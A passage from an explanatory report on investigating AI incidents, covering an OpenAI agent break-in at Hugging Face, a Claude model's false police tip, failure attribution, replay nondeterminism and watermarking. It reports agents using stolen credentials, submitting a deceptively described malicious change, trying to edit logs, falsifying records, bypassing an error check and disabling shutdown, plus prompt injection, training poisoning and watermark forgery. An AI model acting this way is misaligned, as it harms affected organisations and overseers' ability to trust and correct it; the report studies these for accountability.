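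The researchers could not rule out subtler falsification. Their automated search missed at least one case they knew of from elsewhere, so the true share is probably higher than 7%. They doubt that any agent falsified its record on a large scale, because they would then expect to find medium-scale attempts too, and they found none. The argument is fair, but it would fail if one agent had made a sudden advance.

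The copy of the message board has a similar weakness. OpenAI made it on July 20, but by July 19 agents had gained administrator access to systems that hosted the board, which would have made it fairly easy to edit or delete messages. In the transcripts, agents sometimes tried to do this and never succeeded, but the researchers had no transcripts from the later attack on OpenAI's systems. They think significant changes are unlikely, partly because the agents had little reason to make them, but a tamper-evident log would have made this conclusion less dependent on judgement.

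The three researchers could not read all 1,300 such transcripts themselves in six days, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, with errors that took the researchers some time to catch. One analysis agent missed a large amount of data for a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The researchers also misinterpreted some of the evidence themselves. Until their third visit, they thought a recurring name on the board referred to a project phase, but it was the name of an agent that had organised much of the work.

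The analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocuous description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues found no specific case of the model lying to them but are not confident they would have noticed. Repeating part of the analysis with another developer's model would have been a useful safeguard, and Hugging Face's work with GLM-5.2 suggests this was practical.

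### The terms of access

The most obvious criticism of the investigation is that OpenAI chose the period it covered, June 26 to July 13, and supplied the data. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, except a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. The researchers' private report quoted more than 100 extracts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version and removed some details of how the research model had been trained and used.

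The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of them at OpenAI's request. The questions did not cover whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, or how well the company had handled its own investigation. The July 19 attack on OpenAI's infrastructure fell outside the dates under review. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's technical report before it came out, and their task did not include checking its claims. OpenAI says that external advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, helped validate its key findings, but it had hired those advisers itself.

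METR took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. The researchers also disclose that METR depends on good relationships with AI companies and wants to avoid discouraging them from sharing information about serious incidents. They knew their work might make developers less willing to invite outsiders in, and they say this affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their substantive conclusions and believe OpenAI's cooperation sets a good precedent.

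Their reasons are understandable, because OpenAI did not have to let them in. They also kept a useful safeguard, a statement at the top of the report on whether OpenAI removed anything important that the text does not mention. According to the statement, it did not. Still, the absence of harsher criticism may not mean there was nothing to criticise. This matters little for identifying whose models broke into Hugging Face, because OpenAI had already acknowledged, against its own interest, that they were its own. It matters more for judging how the company behaved, though the terms excluded most questions about that.

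### The false tip in Philadelphia

On July 18, two days after Hugging Face's disclosure, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about a real unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Anthropic had told it not to log in, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive, but had not told it not to fill in forms.

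The model wrote, "I may have information regarding this case," and claimed to have seen someone near the scene who matched the description, though the page contained no description. A careful detective might have noticed this, but would more likely have suspected an unreliable witness than an AI model.

Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the tip was marked as spam and never forwarded to the police. The police learned of it when Anthropic told them on October 7, and then found it in the website's records. Anthropic had found the tip in its own test logs on September 28, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The company took 72 days to find the tip and another nine to notify the police, who called the delay "unacceptable".

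The police record confirms that somebody submitted the tip, but the public evidence that Claude wrote it comes from Anthropic. As with OpenAI, the admission is credible because it embarrassed the company. If Anthropic had not searched its logs, or had kept quiet, the tip would probably have stayed in a spam folder and nobody would have known there was an incident to investigate.

A company's search of its own records can also miss incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the cases. The fourth, from January, was in a set of transcripts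 that the search had missed and that Anthropic came across in August while gathering material for METR.

Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An initial filter flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four cases and no others of similar or greater severity. Anthropic published this result on September 9, less than three weeks before it found the Philadelphia tip. The findings are compatible because Anthropic considers the tip much less serious than the break-ins. But a search for serious security incidents can easily miss a harmless-looking message in a web form, so the result is little help in estimating how many smaller incidents remain undiscovered.

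The tip appears in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on October 9, 2026, alongside cases in which Claude ran commands on outside servers or got around restrictions on paid data. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact. It did not name the organisations affected, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It says it notified every government agency involved, and the Philadelphia police then spoke publicly about their case. Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's account of the cases that remain anonymous against the records of the organisations affected.

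## Finding which part of an AI system failed

Investigators may know whose AI system caused harm but not which part of it failed. An AI agent's model, its instructions, the documents it reads and the tools it uses may each come from a different company, so which part failed affects who has to pay for the damage and who has to fix the fault.

### Six explanations for one log

Suppose a property company uses an AI agent to pay its bills. The agent reads an email in which a roofing contractor gives new bank details. It looks the contractor up with a supplier-checking tool, which returns "verified", and pays £40,000 into the new account, which belongs to a fraudster. The log contains the email, the tool's reply and the payment. At least six explanations fit it:

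- The fraudster hid instructions to the agent in the email, a technique called prompt injection.
- The checking tool was faulty and returned "verified" whenever it could not reach its database.
- The property company had told the agent never to hold up a payment over paperwork.
- The model's training was at fault. Someone may have planted examples in the training data that taught it to trust a certain phrase, or ordinary training may have made it too eager to finish tasks.
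- The provider, or a reseller, had swapped the model for a cheaper one that week.
- Everything worked as designed. The fraudster had hacked the contractor's real email account, the tool checked only that the contractor existed, and a careful clerk would have paid too.

Several of these may be true at once. For example, the hidden instructions might have worked only because the company had told the agent not to delay payments.

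Dehghantanha and Homayoun give a similar list of causes, but most of theirs are attacks. Bad instructions and poor design deserve as much attention. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) cites a study of 10,000 agent runs in which a badly specified plan did more damage than no plan.

### What each level of access allows

Dehghantanha and Homayoun classify investigations by what the investigator can access. White-box access covers the weights, the training data and the process that produced the model, and usually only the developer has it. Grey-box access covers the prompts, logs, tool records and stored documents, but not the inside of the model. A company that uses somebody else's model usually has this level of access. An outside regulator often starts with black-box access, which covers only inputs, outputs and their timing.

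The property company has grey-box access. It can disconnect the checking tool from its database to see whether the tool still returns "verified", and it can search the email for hidden instructions. It can also rerun the agent without the rule about paperwork. If the agent then stops paying, the rule probably contributed. But the company can't tell whether somebody tampered with the model's training.

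The developer can search the training data for planted examples, compare the weights with an earlier copy and examine the model's internal activity. Dehghantanha and Homayoun treat the results as indicators of a cause rather than proof, because these methods are often approximate in large models and hard for others to reproduce.

A regulator with black-box access could send the agent similar emails and show that it regularly pays fraudsters, but this would not show whether bad training or a faulty tool was the cause. The provider may also have updated the model since the payment, in which case the regulator would be testing a different system.

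A developer with white-box access to its model can see every weight and still know nothing about the property company's checking tool. Dehghantanha and Homayoun acknowledge that access is often fragmented in this way in practice. A full explanation may therefore need evidence from both companies, though each has a reason to blame the other.

### Which evidence disappears first

Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise investigators to start by collecting the most short-lived evidence they can reach, even if longer-lasting evidence would prove more. Their ranking has nine levels.

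| Order | Evidence | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chip memory holding the model's intermediate calculations | New work may overwrite it within a request |
| 2 | The full text given to the model | Usually until the request ends, unless somebody logs it |
| 3 | Network traffic and tool calls in transit | Only while in transit, unless somebody records them |
| 4 | Working memory of the host computer and agent software | Until the software overwrites it or stops |
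| 5 | Logs of requests and responses | They survive if logging was on |
| 6 | The document store that the model searches | It survives but changes as people edit it |
| 7 | Records of the agent's actions, and its saved memory | They survive if the agent software keeps them |
| 8 | Weights and earlier saved versions of the model | Stable for whoever holds them |
| 9 | Training data and records of how the developer made the model | The most stable, but usually only the developer has them |

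By the time anyone notices the missing £40,000, the first four levels will probably be gone unless somebody arranged to record them. The property company should copy its supplier database before anyone corrects the contractor's entry, because the correction could erase the evidence of a faulty check. The ranking is a sensible rule of thumb, but Dehghantanha and Homayoun have not yet tested their approach on a collection of real investigations.

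### What current methods cannot answer

Even with the right evidence, an investigator may lack a suitable method for analysing it. Staeves and colleagues matched questions an investigator might ask to the traces that could answer them, and judged whether suitable methods exist. They think established methods can show when abnormal behaviour began and whether someone replaced the model during deployment. A replaced model is therefore one of the easier explanations to check, provided the investigator can get the deployment records.

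Tampering with training data is harder to find. The datasets are too large to read by hand, and Staeves and colleagues consider automated searches for anomalies too unreliable. Even if the developer found planted examples, no established method could show how they affected the model. Investigators also have no reliable way to tell from a model's behaviour whether somebody trained a trait into it deliberately or it emerged by accident. Researchers have methods for explaining individual outputs, but nobody knows how uncertain the results are, so the explanations would be difficult to defend in court.

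Staeves and colleagues recommend starting with ordinary documents, such as audits and version histories, and often examining the model last. This is practical, but it could bias an investigation towards faults that show up in documents, since a missing company policy is much easier to find than a few planted training examples.

### How well AI finds the faulty step

Investigators increasingly need AI to read the logs, because agents produce too much text for people to read. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) tested this on 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Three human experts identified the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. They spent about 84 hours on this and were initially unsure about 15 to 30% of their answers.

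The best method for finding the agent that failed gave the whole log to OpenAI's GPT-4o at once and was right 53.5% of the time, compared with about 21% for random guessing. The best method for finding the step had the model read one step at a time and was right 14.2% of the time, barely better than the 12% or so expected from guessing. Accuracy on steps fell to nearly zero for the longest logs, which had 93 to 130 steps. The log of the Hugging Face break-in was much longer, with more than 17,000 actions.

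Later methods are more accurate. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) reports that the best published method finds the right step in 52% of the failures from automatically generated systems and 28% of those from a hand-built one. The paper compares these scores with simple rules that ignore the content of the log. Always naming the first step is right 16% of the time for the first group, and always naming the last step is right 12% of the time for the second. The newer methods clearly beat these rules, but the best original result on the hand-built system, about 9%, did not.

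Naagarajan and Streif also found that some failures have no decisive step. In one set of 596 failed customer-service tasks, they looked for an action after which the agent could no longer succeed, and found one in only 66. In most of the others, the agent gave up while the task was still possible. Benchmarks often label the point of giving up as the decisive step, so a rule that always picks the last step can score as high as 96% without explaining the failures.

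Better records also help. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave an AI investigator the complete records of 220 failures. It named the right agent in 66% of cases and the right step in 30%. When they removed the agents' inputs and the description of the system, the scores fell to 54% and 17%. Letting the investigator re-run the system raised the score for steps only from 30% to 33%.

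These scores depend on what counts as the right answer. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a second agent, assigned to check facts, misses it. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, the first agent is responsible, because correcting its mistake would have saved the task. Chen and colleagues would blame the checker, because the system could still have recovered until the checker missed the error. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that three experts who independently labelled 289 logs disagreed about the faulty step in up to about 60% of cases. The paper argues that benchmarks with a single correct answer underrate AI investigators by marking reasonable answers wrong.

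Investigators may therefore be unable to identify one culprit from a log in a real case. In the roofing case, whether the agent or the tool was at fault depends partly on which was supposed to catch a change of bank details. The property company's contracts and policies may be better evidence of that than the log.

### Confusion or intent

If the model itself chose the harmful action, investigators may also want to know whether it misunderstood the situation. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, calls an action a mistake if the AI system caused harm without realising it, and misalignment if the system knew it was violating the user's intent and went ahead. A simple filter on destructive commands should stop a confused model, but a model that meant to cause harm may find a way around it.

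Researchers have listed ten cases in which alarming behaviour had a more innocent explanation. In one, models solving maths problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down. This looked like self-preservation, but it stopped when the instructions made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems.

They also ran their own experiment on Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They asked it to add an automatic error check to some software and save the change, but the check blocked the save because the software already contained many errors. In 13% of runs, the model violated its instructions by bypassing the check instead of fixing the errors. Its written reasoning included remarks that fixing them "would be a lot of work".

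The researchers treated those remarks as a hypothesis and tested it. When they reduced the number of errors, the model took the shortcut less often, as expected if it was avoiding work. When they described the situation as somebody else's, the model never advised leaving the errors alone, so it had probably understood the task. Finally, they let the model choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. It did not choose a narrower review more often after taking the shortcut.

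The researchers concluded that the model was lazy, but found no substantial evidence of misalignment. The evidence for laziness is fairly good. The last test is less convincing, because a model can knowingly ignore an instruction without trying to hide it. The researchers also warn that the model may have recognised the test or found it confusing.

Experiments like these require a model that investigators can run repeatedly. The outside researchers who examined the Hugging Face break-in could read the agents' reasoning but could not test it this way, because OpenAI had deactivated the main model involved.

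### Why a replay may not reproduce the failure

A transcript can show that a mistake came before a failure, but not that it caused the failure. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that investigators should restore the system to an earlier moment, change one thing the agent has seen, and let it continue. In the roofing case, investigators could delete a suspicious sentence from the email and see whether the agent still pays.

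The difficulty is that a model can respond differently to exactly the same input. Models usually choose each token partly at random. Operators can turn this off by setting the "temperature" to zero, so that the model always takes the most probable token, but the answers from hosted models still vary. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of this variation to the other customers. A server processes requests in batches, and the size of a batch affects the order in which the chips add numbers. Computers round as they go, so the order can change the result:

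(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

The differences inside a model are usually far smaller, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can reverse their order, and the model then generates the rest of its answer from a different token. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that the variation is significant for tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 and negligible near 0 or 1. A replay is therefore least reliable where no token was clearly the most likely.

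A lab sent the same request to a large Qwen model 1,000 times and got 80 different answers, which matched for the first 102 tokens, according to *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable*, a blog post about the experiment. When the lab made the calculations independent of batch size, all 1,000 answers were the same, according to a forum summary of *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*.

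Hardware also affects whether a run can be repeated. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. For one small reasoning model, accuracy on a set of competition maths problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the combinations, and the length of its answers typically varied by about 9,000 tokens. Both differences disappeared when the chips calculated with higher precision. The models that did not write out long reasoning varied by less than 2 points on the same problems, which suggests that long agent runs are especially hard to repeat.

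The rest of the system can also make a replay go wrong. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested saved copies of an agent's environment, with a fixed script in place of the model and a simulated tool that failed at random. Copies of the same saved state always agreed with one another when they started from the same random seed, the number that fixes a program's sequence of random draws. But they differed from the original run in 9 of 24 cases when the tool failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of 24 when it failed 20% of the time. An investigator who compared the copies only with each other would have missed these differences. The saved state had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided when the tool failed, and restoring that position removed every difference.

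Providers can make their models more repeatable. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a repeatable mode for SGLang, a widely used program for running models. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) treats exact repetition as a solvable engineering problem, though current solutions slow the model somewhat. If a provider turns on such a mode only after an incident, the replays will match one another but may all differ from the original run. The mode also cannot restore websites and other outside services that have changed since the incident.

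Investigators therefore need many replays. If a model misbehaves in 13% of runs, as Kimi did, there is about a 25% chance that ten replays will show no misbehavior. If it misbehaves once in 1,000 runs, investigators need about 3,000 replays for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A few clean replays don't rule out the model as the cause or show that the log is false.

Repeated runs can still be good evidence about a cause. Suppose the property company's agent pays the fraudster in 60 of 100 replays with the suspicious sentence in the email, and in 5 of 100 without it. If the sentence never makes payment less likely, about 55 of the 60 payments happened because of it. If the replays also resemble the original run, there is roughly a 92% chance that the sentence caused the real payment.

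## Watermarks in AI-generated text, images and audio

Sometimes investigators have only an AI system's output, such as a propaganda article or a faked photograph. If the provider put a watermark in it, a detector can show which company's tool was probably involved, and therefore whose logs to ask for.

### How a text watermark works

A language model usually has several reasonable choices for the next token, and a text watermark makes use of that freedom. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, published a method that researchers still use as a reference. In its secret-key form, the software does three things before each token:

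1. It combines the key with the previous token to produce a number that looks random.
2. It uses that number to divide the vocabulary into favoured ("green") tokens and the rest ("red").
3. It raises the score of every green token by a fixed amount, and the model then picks a token as usual.

At one setting that Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested, the watermark makes each green token about 7.4 times as likely relative to each red one. If a green word and a red word each had a 50% probability, the model picks the green one 88% of the time with the watermark. If a red word had a 99% probability and the alternatives are green, the model picks the red word 93% of the time. The watermark therefore seldom forces a strange choice, such as a word other than "Obama" after "Barack", but it also leaves hardly any trace in predictable text, such as standard computer code or a famous quotation.

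The detector needs the key but not the model. It recreates the division into green and red at each position, counts the green tokens and calculates a score:

z = (g − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

Here g is the number of green tokens, T is the length of the text in tokens, and γ is the share that would be green by chance. The score is the number of standard deviations by which g exceeds the count expected by chance. *Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision–Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation* (November 2026) still uses this formula.

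Suppose a text has 200 tokens, or about 150 words, and half the vocabulary is green at each token. A writer without the key would produce about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about 7. If the detector counts 130, z is 30 / 7.07, or about 4.2. Under the normal approximation, the chance of a score that high in unmarked text is roughly 1 in 90,000. The exact binomial calculation, which *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) uses, gives about 1 in 75,000.

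### False matches

A 1 in 90,000 chance of a false match is strong evidence when investigators test a single suspicious text, but weaker evidence in a large search. If they scan a million unmarked documents of this length and count 130 or more green tokens as a match, they should expect about 11 false matches. If the search also includes only ten marked documents, more than half of the matches will be wrong. Testing every document against the keys of 20 providers would produce about 220 false matches. Investigators can avoid most of these errors by raising the threshold to 143 green tokens, which cuts the chance of a false match to below 1 in a billion.

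A higher threshold can still catch most marked texts. Kirchenbauer and colleagues generated about 500 marked texts of 200 tokens each, with an average of 159.5 green tokens. At a threshold of z = 4, which gives a false positive rate of about 3 in 100,000, they detected 98.4% of the texts. Most of the texts they missed were predictable, typically passages the model had memorised from human writing.

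These rates give a likelihood ratio of about 33,000, compared with 95 in the earlier example, where a test flagged the true model 95% of the time and any other model 1% of the time. But the calculation assumes that an innocent text can match only by chance, when it could also match because its author quoted a long passage from the model. If 1 in 100 innocent texts contained such a passage, the likelihood ratio would fall to about 100. Investigators should probably worry less about chance matches than about how a genuine watermark could have got into an innocent person's document.

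Repetition can also cause false matches. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a human author who keeps writing the name adds a green token each time. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each repeated phrase only once.

### SynthID-Text

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text has marked text from Gemini since 2024, according to Every's *Claude's Text Watermark, Explained* (2026). It draws several candidates for the next token from the model's probabilities and holds a knockout tournament between them, instead of raising the scores of some tokens. In each round, every candidate gets a score, such as 0 or 1, based on the key and the recent text. The higher score wins, and the software settles ties at random. The overall winner becomes the next token.

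The detector recalculates these scores for the tokens in a document and checks whether they are higher than chance would explain. With one round and two different candidates, the winner has a 75% chance of having a score of 1, instead of 50%. If both candidates are the same token, as often happens in predictable text, the tournament has no effect, so SynthID-Text's watermark is also harder to detect in such text.

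Google DeepMind's text watermarking tool has two modes. According to Nature Asia, one sacrifices a little quality for a stronger mark, and the other preserves quality. Google tested the second in a live trial of about 20 million Gemini responses, some with the watermark and some without. Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024) reports that the researchers compared how often users gave each kind a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and found no loss of quality. The test was very large, but it only measured users' ratings, so investigators can't use it to estimate how often the detector would recognise a text that somebody had since edited.

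In August 2026, Anthropic announced that new Claude models would also watermark their text, using a system that builds on SynthID-Text (Simons, 2026, *Anthropic reveals how Claude secretly watermarks AI-written text*). The Free Press Journal reports that the watermarking applies worldwide to models launched on or after August 2, including when customers reach them through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Older Claude models were not yet covered at the time of the announcement, according to the United Nations University. These older models include the one that sent the false murder tip to the Philadelphia police website in July.

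Short texts remain a problem for watermarking. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the EU's code on marking AI content, said that watermarking harms quality only in very short texts, and that the drafters had set a threshold of 200 tokens after discussing it with major providers (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*). Many scam messages are shorter than that. Watermarks would also have been of little use in the Hugging Face break-in, where the main evidence was a log of commands, which tend to be short and predictable.

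### Images and audio

A picture has far more room for a hidden signal than a paragraph, because software can change millions of pixels slightly without anyone noticing. SynthID's image version uses one neural network to add a faint pattern and another to recognise it. Google intends the pattern to survive cropping, compression, filters and screenshots (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining SynthID*). SynthID also adds signals to video frames and audio waveforms.

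Google says that more than 180 billion items carry SynthID watermarks (gen-ai.news, *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks*, 2026). On October 7, 2026, the company opened a detector to the public at SynthID.com. It recognises images and videos made with tools from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the Korean company Kakao. Romero (2026) reports in *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally* that Apple's models will follow "soon".

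Google's SynthID detector cannot identify the source of images made with non-partner companies' tools. For *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes*, Novak (2026) tested it on a fake picture of Donald Trump made with Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company. The site found no SynthID mark and reported that the picture was "unlikely" to come from a partner's AI but might have been made with another organisation's tool. That was correct, but it left nearly every other image generator as a possible source.

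### Removal

Light editing does not remove a good text watermark. Kirchenbauer and colleagues considered a 1,000-token text from a strict version of their system that allows only green tokens. Even if someone who knew the rules replaced 200 tokens in the most damaging way, z would be about 6.3. Removing the mark from a long text would generally require changing about a quarter of it. In a follow-up, *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), Kirchenbauer and other colleagues had people paraphrase marked text thoroughly. The detector could still find the mark after examining 800 tokens on average, at a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000.

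In *Watermarks in the Sand*, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) call a watermark strong if nobody with realistic computing power can erase it without noticeably harming quality. They prove that no strong watermark can exist if two assumptions hold. The attacker must be able to judge whether an altered output is as good as the original, and must have a way of altering outputs that often preserves quality and can eventually reach a wide range of other good outputs. Repeated alterations can then produce a good output that is almost unrelated to the marked one.

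The first assumption is easier to question, because few people could tell whether a rewritten chemistry protocol still works, even if most can tell whether a propaganda post still reads well. Zhang and colleagues expect both assumptions to become easier to satisfy as models improve, which seems right, since an attacker can use another model as the judge. They also tested an attack on three text watermarks and on image watermarks, and it removed all of them with only minor loss of quality.

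### Forgery

A forged watermark is worse for attribution than a missing one, because it directs investigators to the wrong company. Jovanović, Staab and Vechev showed in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (2024) that they could forge or remove several leading text watermarks without the secret key, for less than $50 and with an average success rate above 80%.

Cryptographers have proposed watermarks that are harder to forge. *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2023) describes a watermark that nobody can detect without the key in any realistic amount of time, so attackers cannot learn to imitate it from samples. *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (Fairoze, Garg and colleagues, 2023) hides a digital signature in the text. Only the holder of a private key can create the signature, but anyone can check it with a public key.

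These designs are consistent with the impossibility proof because they are guaranteed to survive only limited editing. The detectors in *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024), for example, need a long enough passage that is still close to what the model wrote. A hidden signature is usually more fragile than a simple count of green tokens, because a count can tolerate many wrong tokens. Providers may therefore have to choose between a mark that is hard to forge and one that is hard to remove. For attribution, a mark that is hard to forge would be better, because investigators can still use other evidence when a mark is missing.

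No watermark design can prevent the simplest false flag, in which someone asks a company's real model to write the incriminating document, which then carries a genuine watermark.

### What a mark proves

A genuine watermark normally identifies the tool but not the person who used it. Uuk reports that, according to Anthropic, Claude's mark contains no identifying information and nobody can trace it to a person, organisation or chat. Investigators who find the mark still need the provider to search its logs for the text, and the account holder may turn out to be a relay or the victim of a stolen key. The mark could also help show whether a reseller that advertised Claude had secretly used a different company's model.

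A mark also does not show how much of the content came from AI. *Anthropic To Mark Claude Text & Files Under EU AI Act Code* (Southern, 2026) notes that Claude's mark can appear on human writing that the model has only edited. *Anthropic Adding Invisible Watermarks to Claude-Generated Text* (Campus Technology, 2026) reports that Anthropic warns that a quotation can carry the mark into another document, and that text without a mark was not necessarily written by a human.

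Providers could also give each customer a separate code. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* describes a way to do this with mathematical guarantees. But if a provider simply checked a 200-token text against a million customers' keys, with the threshold of 130 green tokens, it would wrongly implicate about 11 of them. User codes therefore need longer texts or stricter thresholds. They would also let a provider trace anonymous writing to its author, which would help identify criminals but endanger whistleblowers and dissidents.

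### Who can run the test

In the original green-list design, anyone who can recreate the green list to detect the mark can also write text that passes the test. Even if the key is secret, attackers who can use a detector can keep editing text until it stops finding the mark. Companies therefore have a good reason to restrict access to text detectors. *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* (Stellman, 2026) reported on November 20 that most people still had no way to test for Claude's mark.

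Relying on the provider to test for its own watermark is a problem when the provider is a suspect, because it can falsely deny a match and nobody else can check. It could also use its key to plant a watermark in someone else's text. A court could reduce the risk of a false denial by giving the provider the disputed text mixed with others whose origin the court already knows, without saying which is which.

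Open-weight models largely escape watermarking. The green-list method and SynthID-Text both work in the software that picks tokens, and the weights stay the same. Someone who downloads the weights can run them with software that leaves out this step. Developers can try to train a mark into the weights, but further training may weaken it. (A mark can also pass, in weakened form, into a model trained on marked text, as *Watermarking LLM-Generated Datasets in Downstream Tasks* (2025) found.)

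### Signed metadata

Content credentials are signed records attached to a file. The main standard is C2PA, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. A C2PA record gives details such as which software or camera made the file and what edits followed. It also includes a hash, a short code calculated from the content. The tool that creates the record signs it with a private key. Anyone can check the signature, and the check fails if somebody has since changed the content or the record.

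A signature is much harder to forge than most watermarks and can be checked without a secret. But the record is attached to the picture rather than part of it, so it is lost in screenshots and many social media uploads. OpenAI has put both C2PA metadata and SynthID watermarks in its images since May 2026, according to The Next Web's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*. Using both is sensible because the watermark may survive when the metadata does not.

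A valid signature proves that a particular key signed the record, but the record may still be false. In 2025, Nikon revoked the certificates for its Z6III camera after a photographer got one of the cameras to sign a picture it had not taken.

### Investigations that relied on watermarks

Fact-checkers have already used watermarks to establish that images were AI-generated. In July 2026, a picture of Senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed spread widely while he was out of public view. Snopes found Google's SynthID watermark in it, according to eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026). The watermark had survived screenshots and sharing across several platforms.

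In an earlier case, five British news organisations published pictures of an earthquake in Afghanistan that Google Lens flagged as "made with Google AI". They removed the pictures after the fact-checking charity Full Fact contacted them, according to the charity's *'Afghanistan earthquake' images used by major UK media outlets* (2025). Full Fact also found SynthID marks in the pictures and sound of four fake videos of Muslims praying in British streets. The marks did not show who had made the content in any of these cases.

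The test has also misled people. In January 2026, the White House posted a picture of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong crying during her arrest. The Intercept asked Google's chatbot, Gemini, to check it for a SynthID mark. Gemini's first answer was that Google's AI had probably generated or modified the picture, and The Intercept published this as fact. When its journalists repeated the test, the second answer was that the picture was authentic, and the third was that Google's AI had not made it. The Intercept's *Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide* (2026) says that Google could not explain the difference.

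The picture was certainly altered. The Homeland Security Secretary had posted a version of the same scene in which Levy Armstrong was calm, and the White House did not dispute the change. The contradictory answers did not settle whether somebody had used Google's tool. The Intercept had kept the files but not the exact wording of its first request, which made the result harder to reproduce. An investigator should save the files, the exact wording of requests, and the detector's full output.

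Part of the trouble is that users reached the detector through a chatbot. Schenk (2026), in *Warning*, an analysis for the fact-checking site Lead Stories, showed that Gemini repeated its result for the first file in a conversation when asked about later ones. It therefore reported real photographs as watermarked and AI images as unmarked. Google fixed the fault in July. Novak saw a different error in October, when Gemini correctly identified a fake picture of Trump but then described an "original photograph" that apparently never existed. A separate detector without a chatbot avoids errors of this kind.

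That same month, Full Fact (2026) reported that Google's tool had labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI. The people who posted them denied it, and Google updated the tool after the investigation. The denials alone do not prove the tool was wrong, because someone who shares a picture may not know how it was edited. But the case is a reason to look for supporting evidence, such as the original camera file, before accusing anyone.

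### Marking laws in late 2026

In the European Union, Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that machines can detect. The duty took effect on August 2, 2026, but providers with systems already on the market had until December 2 (Ball, 2026, *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

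The law does not prescribe a particular watermark. The European Commission published a voluntary code of practice in June 2026, and Jones Day expects it to become an important reference point for showing compliance (*European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice*, 2026). Anthropic has signed the code. The Commission plans to review it at least every two years because marking and detection methods are changing quickly.

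China's labelling rules have applied since September 1, 2025. They require visible labels on much AI-generated content and hidden labels in file metadata. The hidden label contains the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content. A provider may omit the visible label if a user asks, but must then keep a record for at least six months of who received the content. The rules encourage but do not require watermarks.

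California's AI Transparency Act took effect in the same week as the European duty, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. It covers images, video and audio, but not text, from providers with more than a million monthly users. These providers must offer a free public detection tool and embed a hidden disclosure with the provider's name, the system and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier.

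The Chinese reference number and the Californian identifier could be especially useful to investigators. If a provider stores the number with the original request, it can use the number to find the account behind a picture, without searching its logs for a matching output. The public would still see only which system made the picture, because California does not allow the detection tool to reveal personal information about the user.

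## Recognising a model from its unmarked outputs

When a text has no watermark, investigators can still look for fingerprints, which are patterns that differ between models. If they have only text from an incident, such as a batch of scam emails, they have to work with that. If the system is still running, they can also ask it their own questions and compare its answers with those of known models.

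### Naming the model behind a text

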